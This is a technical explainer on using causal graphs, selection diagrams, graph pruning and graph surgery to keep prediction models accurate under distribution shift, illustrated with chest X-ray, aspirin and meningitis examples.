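# Using causal structure to prevent failures of learned prediction models

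## Why accurate predictors fail when conditions change

A prediction model estimates one variable, the target, from others, the inputs. For example, it might estimate whether a patient has pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the smallest average error over all the training data. The model can therefore use any association that lowers this error, whether it reflects cause and effect or an accident of where the data came from. Accidental associations, called spurious correlations, can vanish or reverse in another hospital, region or year, and a model that relied on them then loses its accuracy.

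Causal methods try to anticipate such failures and train predictors that avoid them. They start from the observation that a variable's relation to its direct causes tends to survive changes that break its other associations. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, but its use in training predictors is much more recent.

An environment is a setting that produces data, such as a hospital or a time period. Training environments supply the training data, and the deployment environment is where people use the model. A distribution shift is any difference between environments in the joint distribution of inputs and target.

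### The chest X-ray case

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

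The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled score was higher than both because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the pooled test set, nearly three times in four the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A network that can only tell the two hospitals apart ranks all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues ranked X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, ignoring the image, and got 0.861. A good part of the 0.931 therefore had little to do with detecting pneumonia in the lungs, and Indiana's 0.815 looks more like the network's ordinary performance without the advantage of telling these hospitals apart than like a collapse.

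A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own.

The most telling evidence comes from training sets built to differ only in how pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The internal rise is well supported, but the drop at Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Internal results beat external ones in only three of five comparisons.

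Standard testing would have missed these failures. A developer splits one dataset at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the rest. This catches overfitting, where a model memorises its training cases, and these networks passed. But both parts come from the same joint distribution, so a spurious correlation is as strong in the test part as in the training part. The test score estimates the average error under the training distribution, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

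Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. A neural network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from its emergency department ones without error, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

### Kinds of shift

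Write X for the inputs and Y for the target. The usual classification asks which part of their joint distribution has changed.

- Covariate shift: the distribution of X changes and the distribution of Y given X stays the same. A clinic has older patients than the training hospital, but a patient of a given age and blood pressure runs the same risk of a stroke.
- Label shift, or target shift: the distribution of Y changes and the distribution of X given Y stays the same. Influenza is commoner in January than in June, and it produces the same symptoms.
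- Concept shift: the distribution of Y given X changes. Two hospitals label the same X-ray differently because one counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia.

These kinds of shift overlap. If a sign appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the sign an 82% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, but only an 8% chance at Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%. Only the pneumonia rate has changed, which is label shift, but the distribution of Y given X is also very different.

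The classification also leaves out why the data changed, and the effect of a change depends on the direction of causation. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, point out that if the inputs X cause the target Y, a change in X can be expected to leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged. If the inputs are effects of the target, a change in them usually alters that distribution. Most real problems have inputs of both kinds, along with some that only share a cause with the target, so covariate shift may hold for some inputs and fail for others, and telling them apart requires a causal graph.

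### Causal graphs, interventions and d-separation

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives a small medical example in which the model predicts lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin, so the graph has an arrow from smoking to aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. The records include aspirin and chest pain but not smoking.

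Smoking is the target's only direct cause, or causal parent. It is also a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the target and an input (aspirin). Chest pain is an anti-causal feature, an input caused by the target.

Each variable has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes. One can write it as an equation with a noise term or as a conditional distribution, and the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

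P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(aspirin | smoking) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Probability theory allows other factorisations of the same joint distribution, but they do not describe processes. The online notes *From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation* (2023) illustrate this with altitude and temperature. The distribution of temperature given altitude reflects physics and still holds if someone moves the thermometer uphill. Heating a village does not change its altitude, so the distribution of altitude given temperature does not describe a physical process.

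Moving the thermometer is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. An intervention on X is written do(X). In the aspirin example, patients who take aspirin have more lung cancer than average because more of them smoke. A trial that assigned aspirin at random would be an intervention, do(aspirin). It would remove the arrow from smoking to aspirin, and patients who were given aspirin would have the same cancer rate as those who weren't.

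The paths between variables in a graph show which variables carry information about each other. A path is open or closed depending on which variables one already knows ("conditions on"), and every path is built from three kinds of pattern.

- Chain: smoking → cancer → pain. The path is open until one conditions on the middle variable. Once a doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, smoking adds nothing about pain by this route.
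- Fork: cancer ← smoking → aspirin. Again the path is open until one conditions on the middle variable. Aspirin goes with cancer in the whole population, but among smokers alone the association disappears.
- Collider: cancer → pain ← aspirin. Here the path is closed until one conditions on the middle variable or on one of its effects. Among patients in pain, someone who hurts despite taking aspirin is likelier to have a serious cause.

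A set of variables d-separates two others if it closes every path between them, and the two are then independent given that set. For example, smoking and pain are not independent given cancer alone, because the path through aspirin is still open.

Hospitals may differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers. Prescribing policy is then another cause of aspirin use, which makes aspirin a collider on the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← policy. Conditioning on aspirin, or on its effect, chest pain, opens that path. Any model that predicts cancer from the recorded inputs in the ordinary way therefore depends on the local policy, even though policy has no effect on cancer. If a model is trained where doctors give aspirin to nearly every smoker and to few others, it will treat aspirin as evidence of smoking and hence of cancer. It will then flag healthy people at a hospital that gives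 aspirin to everybody, because aspirin is not evidence of smoking there. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra marks on the variables whose mechanisms may differ between settings, as prescribing does here.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

The argument about aspirin assumed that a new prescribing policy replaces P(aspirin | smoking) and leaves the other three factors unchanged. Causal approaches to prediction depend mainly on this assumption, called modularity. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) defines interventions so that intervening on some variables does not change the equation of any other. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that a mechanism is a property of the physical world and should not depend on its inputs.

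Modularity means that mechanisms can change separately, but several may still change at once. Mount Sinai and Indiana differed in several ways: most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners used on inpatients, all of Indiana's came from outpatients, and Mount Sinai's labels counted a case as positive when the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility. The assumption also depends on the graph being correct. If doctors who prescribe more aspirin also ask about pain more carefully, "policy" affects two mechanisms, and a graph that shows it affecting only one is wrong.

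### Reactive and proactive methods

Subbaswamy and colleagues classify the remedies by when information about the deployment environment becomes available. A reactive method uses data from that environment to adapt the model. The standard example is reweighting under covariate shift, which gives each training case the weight P_deploy(x) / P_train(x) so that the training set resembles the deployment population. If 10% of training patients and 50% of deployment patients are over 70, each training patient over 70 gets a weight of 5. Reweighting needs only unlabelled data from deployment, but it fails if the distribution of Y given X also changes or if the training data contain no patients over 70.

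A proactive method must produce a model before any deployment data exist, and that model must work once deployed. The developer may be selling to hospitals that have not signed up yet, or there may be too many environments to sample. In some cases the data cannot exist beforehand, because people react to the model. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Customers who can query the price will change whichever is cheaper to change. Either change can lower the premium, but only adding safety features also lowers the risk.

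Proactive methods do not need data from deployment, but they rely on assumptions instead. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that one can test on training data whether a relation is the same across the training environments, but not whether it will also hold at deployment. They doubt that anything useful can be proved without assuming that it will. With unlimited labelled data from deployment, this assumption is unnecessary because one can train on those data.

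### The worst-case result for causal parents

A proactive developer who does not know which environment is coming can aim for the smallest worst-case error over all the environments considered possible. The basic result is that the predictor built on the target's causal parents alone achieves this if the inputs include all of those parents, the target's own mechanism is the same in every environment, and interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large. This predictor is stable, meaning that the relation between its inputs and the target is the same in every environment considered.

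This way of connecting causality with robustness is the subject of Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, and the 2023 notes on that paper sketch the linear case. Let Y = β·X + ε, where β is zero for every input that is not a causal parent and the noise ε has variance σ². Suppose a model predicts b·X instead. Under the intervention do(X = x) its mean squared error is

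σ² + ((β − b)·x)²

If b differs from β in any coordinate, some choice of x makes the second term as large as one likes. If b equals β, the error is σ² whatever x is.

A small example has one cause and one effect. Let X₁ be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a lung disease and X₂ a blood marker that rises with severity:

Y = X₁ + ε  and  X₂ = Y + η

with X₁, ε and η independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary training on both inputs arrives at (X₁ + X₂)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal-parent predictor is X₁ and its error is 1, twice as large. Now suppose a faulty instrument reports the same value c for every patient. The error of the ordinary predictor becomes 1 + (1 + c²)/4, which is 1.25 at c = 0 and 26.25 at c = 10. The error of the causal-parent predictor is still 1.

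At c = 0, the marker is at its usual average, yet the ordinary predictor already does worse than the causal one. The reading isn't extreme, so the loss comes from the broken link between marker and disease. Christiansen and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of models with hidden variables. They show that the causal function is worst-case optimal if the possible interventions include at least one that makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables.

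Each of the three conditions is doing work.

Every parent of the target must be among the inputs, because leaving one out can distort the apparent effects of the others. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients and does not record how sick they were. The drug helps, but patients who received it die more often, so a model trained on these records will treat the drug as a sign of danger. Its predictions will then be wrong at a hospital that gives the drug to everyone. The drug's true causal effect might still be the best basis for prediction in the worst case, but plain regression cannot recover it. Christiansen and colleagues separate the question of whether the causal function predicts best in the worst case from the question of whether it can be recovered. They mention instrumental variables, which influence an input and affect the target only through that input, as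 one way to recover the function despite a hidden confounder. Even in a machine built for the purpose, it is hard to be sure that no variable is missing. Kühne and colleagues worked with a laboratory light tunnel whose causal graph is partly known, and statistical tests contradicted some of the independencies that the apparent graph implied. They guess that something unrecorded, such as background light, influenced the sensors.

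A predictor based on the target's causal parents, meaning its direct causes, learns how those causes produce the target, so it stays reliable only if that mechanism stays fixed. If a new virus makes the same exposure twice as dangerous, or a hospital changes what it counts as pneumonia, the causal parents no longer predict the target as they did. If the mechanism can change without limit, no choice of inputs helps.

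When interventions are small, a predictor that uses only the causal parents can be less accurate than necessary. Suppose the instrument in the example adds a constant error s to every reading of the marker. The ordinary predictor's error is then 0.5 + s²/4, which stays below the causal predictor's error of 1 as long as s is smaller than about 1.4. A developer who is sure of that bound should use the marker. But Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions can do worse than the causal one when the real set turns out to be larger.

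Large interventions can also push the inputs outside the range of the training data. A linear function can be extended beyond that range without further assumptions, but Christiansen and colleagues show that extending a more flexible function requires some assumption about its shape.

The worst case may be rare, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare average performance in a linear model like the one above, where the strength of the target's effect on X₂ varies at random between environments. If that strength averages zero, the predictor that ignores X₂ does better on average than ordinary training on pooled data. Otherwise, it does better only if the strength varies enough. These results apply to a fairly special model, and in comparisons on real data, ordinary training has often done about as well as causal methods.

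A more practical objection is that causal parents can provide very little information about the target. An X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, so a predictor restricted to causes could not use it. Kühne and colleagues show that this restriction is often stricter than necessary. Their stable blanket starts with the causal parents and adds the effects of the target that nobody can manipulate, unless they lie downstream of an effect that somebody can manipulate. It also adds the other direct causes of the included effects. Under every intervention the setting allows, a predictor that uses this larger set is at least as accurate as one that uses only the parents. This only partly solves the problem for the X-ray, because the hospital also leaves traces on the image. The whole image therefore stays excluded unless someone can separate the lungs from those traces.

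The stable blanket also has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor only if interventions can destroy enough of the information in the variables it leaves out. Kühne and colleagues construct a case where they cannot. The target is a fair coin flip, and one of its effects, B, can be manipulated. Another effect, A, equals the target when B is 0 and differs from it with some probability p below one half when B is 1. The stable blanket excludes B because it can be manipulated and A because it is downstream of B. That leaves no inputs, so the prediction is always one half and the mean squared error is 0.25. A predictor that uses both A and B has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is below 0.25, however B is manipulated.

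## Writing down which parts of the process may change

The results for causal parents and the stable blanket assume that the developer already knows which mechanisms can change. A selection diagram records that knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use selection diagrams to work out what a trial in one city implies for another. They start from a causal graph that holds in both cities and draw an arrow from an extra node, S, to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them.

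Leaving a variable unmarked is a substantial assumption, because it means that the variable's mechanism is the same in both cities. Marking it assumes very little, since a mark only allows the mechanism to differ. A researcher who marks every variable assumes nothing about what the cities share, and so can't carry anything over from one to the other.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal relation directly transportable if it holds in the new population without adjustment. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment cures 20% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and New York differs only in the ages of its patients. The cure rate within each age group is directly transportable, but the overall rate has to be recalculated using data on ages in New York. If 30% of patients are older in Los Angeles and 50% in New York, the overall rate is 26% in Los Angeles and 30% in New York.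 A developer with no data from deployment can't make such adjustments, so the relation between inputs and target has to hold without them. By analogy with direct transportability, Subbaswamy and colleagues call a predictor stable if, given the inputs, the marks carry no further information about the target.

### Drawing the diagram

There are four steps. In the aspirin example they go as follows.

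1. List the variables that play a part in producing the data, including any that nobody recorded. Here they are lung cancer (T), chest pain (C), aspirin (A) and smoking (K), which is unrecorded.
2. Draw an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects: K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C.
3. Ask of each variable whether the process that produces it might differ where the model will be used. Here only the prescribing policy does, so the diagram gets one mark, S → A.
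4. Propose a set of inputs and check whether it d-separates the target from every mark. If it does, a predictor that uses those inputs is stable.

Two paths lead from the mark to lung cancer, and each possible set of inputs leaves them open or closed:

| Inputs | S → A ← K → T | S → A → C ← T | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | closed | closed | yes |
| Aspirin | open | closed | no |
| Chest pain | open | open | no |
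| Aspirin and chest pain | open | closed | no |

As the previous section explained, using either aspirin or pain as an input opens the path through smoking. The other path opens only if pain is an input and aspirin is not. Only the empty set of inputs therefore keeps both paths closed.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of patients smoke, and that lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of everyone else, so 2.8% of all patients have it. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of other patients, 7.2% of the patients on aspirin have lung cancer. At a hospital that gives aspirin to half of each group, the figure is 2.8%. A predictor with no inputs gives the correct average risk at both hospitals, but it is useless for diagnosis because it assigns every patient the same 2.8% risk. The next section describes an estimator built by Subbaswamy and colleagues that recovers some of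 the information in aspirin and pain.

The list in step 1 should also cover how patients came to be in the data. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that screens for meningitis. Some of its patients take beta blockers, drugs that lower blood pressure. A local clinic treats people with chronic conditions, so those who take beta blockers and don't have meningitis rarely come to the hospital. Beta blocker use and meningitis therefore both affect who appears in the hospital's records, and the training set contains only those patients. As a result, taking beta blockers is associated with meningitis in the training data even if the two are otherwise unrelated, and the association may be absent in a town without such a clinic.

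### Choosing inputs from the graph

Subbaswamy and colleagues call this sort of feature selection "graph pruning". The developer looks for a set of inputs Z such that P(T | Z) is the same in every environment the diagram allows, then trains an ordinary model on Z alone. If several sets meet this condition, the natural choice is the one that gives the most accurate model.

Checking every set becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. Subbaswamy and Saria instead give a procedure that starts with all the recorded inputs and follows open paths outward from the target, shortest first. If a path runs through a hidden confounder that behaves differently across environments, or through the selection of patients, the procedure removes the input at the end of that path.

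The main meningitis example has the same structure as the aspirin one. Smoking, which is again unrecorded, raises the risk of meningitis and also leads to heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. Both meningitis and beta blockers lower blood pressure. The procedure first removes beta blockers from the inputs, because smoking links them to meningitis. But removing them opens the path from smoking through beta blockers to blood pressure, so the procedure has to remove blood pressure as well, which leaves the model with no inputs.

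*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for the largest stable set when there are no hidden confounders. The set contains all inputs except the target's direct effects whose mechanisms shift and all descendants of those effects. This set gives the same predictor as the stable blanket of the previous section. It can be larger than the blanket, but the extra inputs add no information about the target. The rule requires that the target's own mechanism has no mark. If it has one, no set of inputs is stable, not even the empty set.

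The rule follows from how colliders behave. Conditioning on a marked variable, or on one of its effects, links the mark to that variable's other causes. This is harmless if those causes are also inputs, because conditioning on them closes the path again. But the link does harm if one of the causes is the target, so the inputs must exclude marked effects of the target. They must also exclude the descendants of those effects, which would open the same path.

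A hidden confounder breaks the rule because nobody can condition on it. If the hospitals recorded smoking, aspirin would stop being a problem. Aspirin has a mark but is not an effect of cancer, so the rule would keep smoking, aspirin and pain. Dropping aspirin as a precaution, because its mechanism shifts, would leave smoking and pain, which are not a stable set because conditioning on pain opens the path S → A → C ← T. Whether a given pain score points to cancer depends on how likely the patient is to be on aspirin, which varies by hospital. If hospitals instead differed in how they measure pain but not in how they prescribe aspirin, the rule would drop pain and keep smoking and aspirin.

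With hidden confounders, there may be no single largest stable set. Kostin and colleagues note that a problem with d inputs can have as many as 2^(d/4) stable sets that no larger stable set contains. For 40 inputs, that is up to 1,024 sets, and the graph alone doesn't show which of them predicts best.

### Checking the marks against data

With data from two environments, a developer can test where the marks belong. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) does this by testing, one variable at a time, whether the variable's distribution given its causal parents is the same in both environments. The test must account for the parents because a change in one variable also alters everything downstream of it. A hospital with more smokers will have more lung cancer even if smoking causes cancer in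 the same way there, and in that case cancer should not get a mark.

Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict the environment from the parents alone, and use its output to weight the cases so that the parents have the same distribution in both environments. They then compare the variable's weighted average between the two environments, and repeat the comparison on resampled data. Averaging images is not useful, so for images they compare the outputs of a model that predicts the diagnosis.

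On random splits of a single dataset, where there is no difference to find, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should. Results varied more in smaller samples. When some of the younger patients with one skin condition were removed to create a shift, the test identified the altered variables.

Schrouff and colleagues then applied the test to two medical models whose fairness did not carry over to new settings. One model, trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service, identified skin conditions from photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 1 percentage point on new cases from the same service, but by nearly 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

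In the graph they drew, age and sex affect the skin condition, and all of these affect the image. Every part of it needed a mark:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40.
- Three of the 27 diagnostic categories had different rates even after adjustment for age and sex.
- The images differed even after adjustment for age, sex and diagnosis. Among women over 65 with one particular diagnosis, for example, a typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States, though this comparison involved only 79 cases.

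Since the diagnosis itself has a mark, graph pruning has no stable set to offer.

The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on general units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and tested it on the hospital's cardiac units. They marked demographics, existing illnesses and treatments as differing between the two. After adjusting for those three, they found no significant difference in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. They point out that selecting features to keep fairness measures constant would still leave no usable input. Stable prediction is a different requirement, and demographics, illnesses and treatments together might well qualify as a stable set for predicting length of stay.

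That would be weak evidence, though, because the test compares averages and can miss other differences. In a small sample, it can miss differences in averages too. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using it to flag likely problems rather than to establish that a relation is invariant.

They also show that applying a remedy without considering the marks can make a disparity worse. When they adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, the accuracy gap between those groups fell from 7 percentage points to 0.8 in the general units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

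### Missing confounders and missing marks

The test assumes the graph is correct, so an error in the graph can put a mark in the wrong place. The intensive-care data did not include the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else about a patient and differs between general and cardiac units. This variable alone could account for all three marks.

The same thing can happen in the aspirin example if the modeller never thinks of smoking. At the hospital that gives aspirin mainly to smokers, 7.2% of patients on aspirin have lung cancer, compared with 1.2% of the rest, so the modeller draws an arrow from aspirin to cancer. The new graph is consistent with all of that hospital's data, but it is wrong about what will carry over to other hospitals. In this graph, aspirin is a recorded cause of cancer, and conditioning on it closes every path from the prescribing mark. Aspirin therefore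 passes the check, alone or together with pain. A model that uses aspirin alone will then predict a 7.2% risk for patients on aspirin at a hospital where their actual risk is 2.8%.

Data from the second hospital would reveal a problem, because aspirin and cancer are related differently there. But on the modeller's graph, the test would mark cancer, even though only the prescribing policy has changed.

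Sometimes the recorded data are not enough to determine where a mark belongs. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that people in New York and Los Angeles differ in their language skills and that neither dataset includes age. Two explanations fit the data equally well. One is that the New Yorkers are older, in which case the Los Angeles trial result needs adjusting, because age affects how people respond to the treatment. The other is that the two populations are the same age but New Yorkers acquire their language skills earlier, in which case the result holds as it stands.

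A developer also can't count on the training data to pick the right inputs without a graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin example in ten environments with different prescribing policies. They ran the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which tests whether a set of inputs has the same relation to the target in all the training environments. The method selected both aspirin and pain in 70% of 500 runs.

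Leaving out a mark causes errors even when every arrow is correct. Hospitals surely differ in how many of their patients smoke, as well as in how they prescribe, so smoking needs a mark too. If 40% of patients at a third hospital smoke, 4.6% of its patients have lung cancer, and even the predictor with no inputs is wrong there. Because nobody recorded smoking, no set of inputs can close the path S → K → T, so no set is stable.

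Marking every doubtful part of the process as changeable is safer, but it can exclude useful inputs. Kostin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The training and deployment populations have different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the other group shifts as well. If it does, only the causes are stable, but if it doesn't, that group is stable too, and using it with the causes may improve prediction.

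Kostin and colleagues keep both sets as candidates. When the graph is uncertain too, they collect the largest stable sets from every graph that might be right. They then use a small number of labelled cases from the deployment environment to choose among these sets.

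## Predicting without the parts that change

In the aspirin example, graph pruning left no inputs for predicting lung cancer, although aspirin and chest pain both carry information about it. Aspirin use is associated with smoking, but that association depends on local prescribing policy. Aspirin also affects chest pain, which changes what the pain indicates about cancer, and this effect is the same at every hospital. Pruning can only keep aspirin or drop it. The graph surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues removes the association with smoking and keeps the effect on pain.

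It belongs to the line of work on transportability that Pearl and Bareinboim began. The idea is to predict from an imagined process in which an intervention, do(A), gives each patient the aspirin value they actually have. With T for lung cancer, C for chest pain and K for smoking, this deletes the factor P(A | K) from the joint distribution. What remains, after summing over smoking, is

P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T) × P(C | T, A)

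Dividing by the sum over both values of T gives a probability of cancer for each combination of aspirin and pain. Neither factor depends on prescribing policy, and a developer can estimate both from one hospital's records without knowing who smokes.

### The procedure

For a general graph, the estimator takes six steps.

1. Redraw the graph over the recorded variables alone. An arrow joins two of them if one affects the other directly or through unrecorded variables, and a double-headed arrow joins them if they share an unrecorded cause. The aspirin graph becomes T → C ← A with T ↔ A, where the double-headed arrow stands for smoking. A mark on an unrecorded variable moves to the recorded variables it affects.
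2. Collect the recorded variables that have marks. Here that is aspirin.
3. Intervene on all of them. This deletes every arrow into them, including the arrows from the marks, so no path connects a mark to the target any more.
4. Run the ID algorithm, which Tian, Shpitser and Pearl developed in the 2000s. It either returns a formula for the interventional distribution in terms of the training distribution or reports that no such formula exists.
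5. Repeat step 4 for every subset of the unmarked inputs, because a formula may exist for a small set of inputs and not for the full one. The search also tries intervening on the target itself, which sometimes makes a formula available.
6. Fit the pieces of each formula with any kind of model, normalise over the values of the target, and measure the loss on held-out training data. Keep the estimator with the lowest loss.

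Step 4 is necessary because of hidden confounders. The hospital in the earlier example gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients and does not record how sick they were. A useful drug given to very sick patients and a useless one given to slightly less sick patients can produce identical records, so no calculation on those records can recover the drug's effect.

The ID algorithm detects such cases from the graph. It sorts the recorded variables into groups connected by double-headed arrows. In simple graphs like these two, a variable's mechanism can be removed if none of the variable's direct effects are in its group. Aspirin shares a group with cancer, but its only direct effect is pain, which forms a group by itself, so aspirin's mechanism can be removed. The drug's mechanism can't be removed because the drug directly affects survival, which is in its group.

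### The aspirin example in numbers

Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of other patients have lung cancer, so the overall rate is 20%. Among patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain if they take no aspirin and 40% if they do. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 20% and 5%. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of other patients, and hospital 2 gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of other patients.

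Consider a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain. At hospital 1 most people on aspirin smoke, so 26% of them have cancer, and Bayes' rule gives this patient a risk of

0.26 × 0.4 / (0.26 × 0.4 + 0.74 × 0.05) = 0.74

At hospital 2, only 14% of people on aspirin have cancer, and the same calculation gives 0.57. Surgery instead uses the overall cancer rate, which is 20% at both hospitals, and gives 0.67. That would be the true risk at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking.

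The mean squared errors over all patients are as follows.

| Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible from aspirin and pain | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Model trained at hospital 1 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Surgery | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| No inputs (graph pruning) | 0.160 | 0.160 |

At hospital 2, the ordinary model trained at hospital 1 has an error about 0.012 above the minimum possible, and surgery's error is about 0.003 above it. Surgery's error is also about 0.003 above the minimum at hospital 1, where the ordinary model is the best possible. Pruning's error is 0.035 above the minimum at one hospital and 0.043 above it at the other, so in this example most of the information it discards was safe to use. Surgery's error still differs between the hospitals, because a stable predictor applies the same relation everywhere but how well that relation fits varies.

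### Which problems surgery can solve

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete. Any estimator it returns is stable, because the procedure intervenes on every marked variable. If the procedure fails, no stable surgery estimator exists for that graph, though stable predictors of other kinds may exist. Both results depend on the graph and its marks being correct.

They also prove that one can rewrite any stable set of inputs as an interventional distribution that the search covers. Surgery therefore succeeds whenever pruning does, and the aspirin example shows that it can also succeed when pruning finds nothing useful.

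A second example is the front-door graph, in which pruning finds no stable set at all. Suppose doctors choose a drug's dose partly by how ill the patient looks, which nobody records, and the dose affects recovery only through the drug's concentration in the blood. Dosing policy varies between hospitals. A predictor with no inputs depends on that policy because doses affect recovery. Adding dose or concentration as an input opens the path through illness. Surgery gives

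P(recovery | do(dose), concentration) = Σ P(recovery | dose′, concentration) × P(dose′)

where the sum runs over all the doses in the training data. At a given concentration, patients on different doses differ in how ill they are. Weighting the doses by how common they are overall restores the general mix of patients, so a high concentration no longer counts as a sign of severe illness.

Surgery can also handle a target whose own mechanism has a mark, even though no set of inputs is stable in that case. It then intervenes on the target as well and predicts it from its effects. If hospitals differ in how many patients smoke and in how they prescribe, step 1 moves the mark on smoking to both cancer and aspirin, which leaves only the factor P(C | T, A).

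Leaving out P(T) makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate, because normalising over the target then amounts to assuming that cancer and no cancer are equally likely before one looks at the symptoms. The patient on aspirin with chest pain gets a predicted risk of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89. The mean squared error at hospital 1 is 0.177, which is worse than predicting 20% for everybody. The estimator still measures how strongly the symptoms point to cancer, but a hospital would have to combine it with its own cancer rate to get usable probabilities.

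### Counterfactual normalization

A year before graph surgery, Subbaswamy and Saria proposed counterfactual normalization, a different way to recover information that pruning discards. In their meningitis example, pruning leaves the model with no inputs. Counterfactual normalization adds back an adjusted blood pressure, which is the value the patient would have had without beta blockers.

The developer fits a regression that models blood pressure as the sum of the effects of meningitis and beta blockers, then subtracts the estimated drug effect from each patient's reading. The adjusted reading no longer depends on whether the patient received the drug, so an ordinary classifier can use it as an input.

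The subtraction works only if the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis. Otherwise the size of the correction would depend on the diagnosis, which is what the model is trying to predict. This condition fails in the aspirin example, where aspirin cuts the rate of pain by 40 percentage points in cancer patients and by 15 in others. Surgery doesn't require the condition because it models P(C | T, A) directly. The adjustment also requires the unstable path to pass through a recorded cause of blood pressure, because otherwise there is no effect to subtract.

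Counterfactuals also have an advantage, which *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes in terms of deleting arrows. Conditioning can only close paths, and it often closes stable ones along with unstable ones. An intervention deletes every arrow into a variable, while a counterfactual adjustment can delete a single arrow and leave the variable's other causes in place. Each approach can express all the stable predictors of the one before it, but the additional ones may be impossible to estimate from the training data.

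Subbaswamy and Saria tested the adjustment on two simulated hospitals where a chronic condition was associated with the disease in opposite directions. An ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.95 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second, while the adjusted model's went from 0.96 to 0.97. They also trained a model on the adjusted blood pressure together with the unadjusted variables. When they added enough noise to the adjusted values, this model did better at the second hospital than the model that used the adjusted values alone, because a bad adjustment destroys the information in blood pressure as well as the part that varies.

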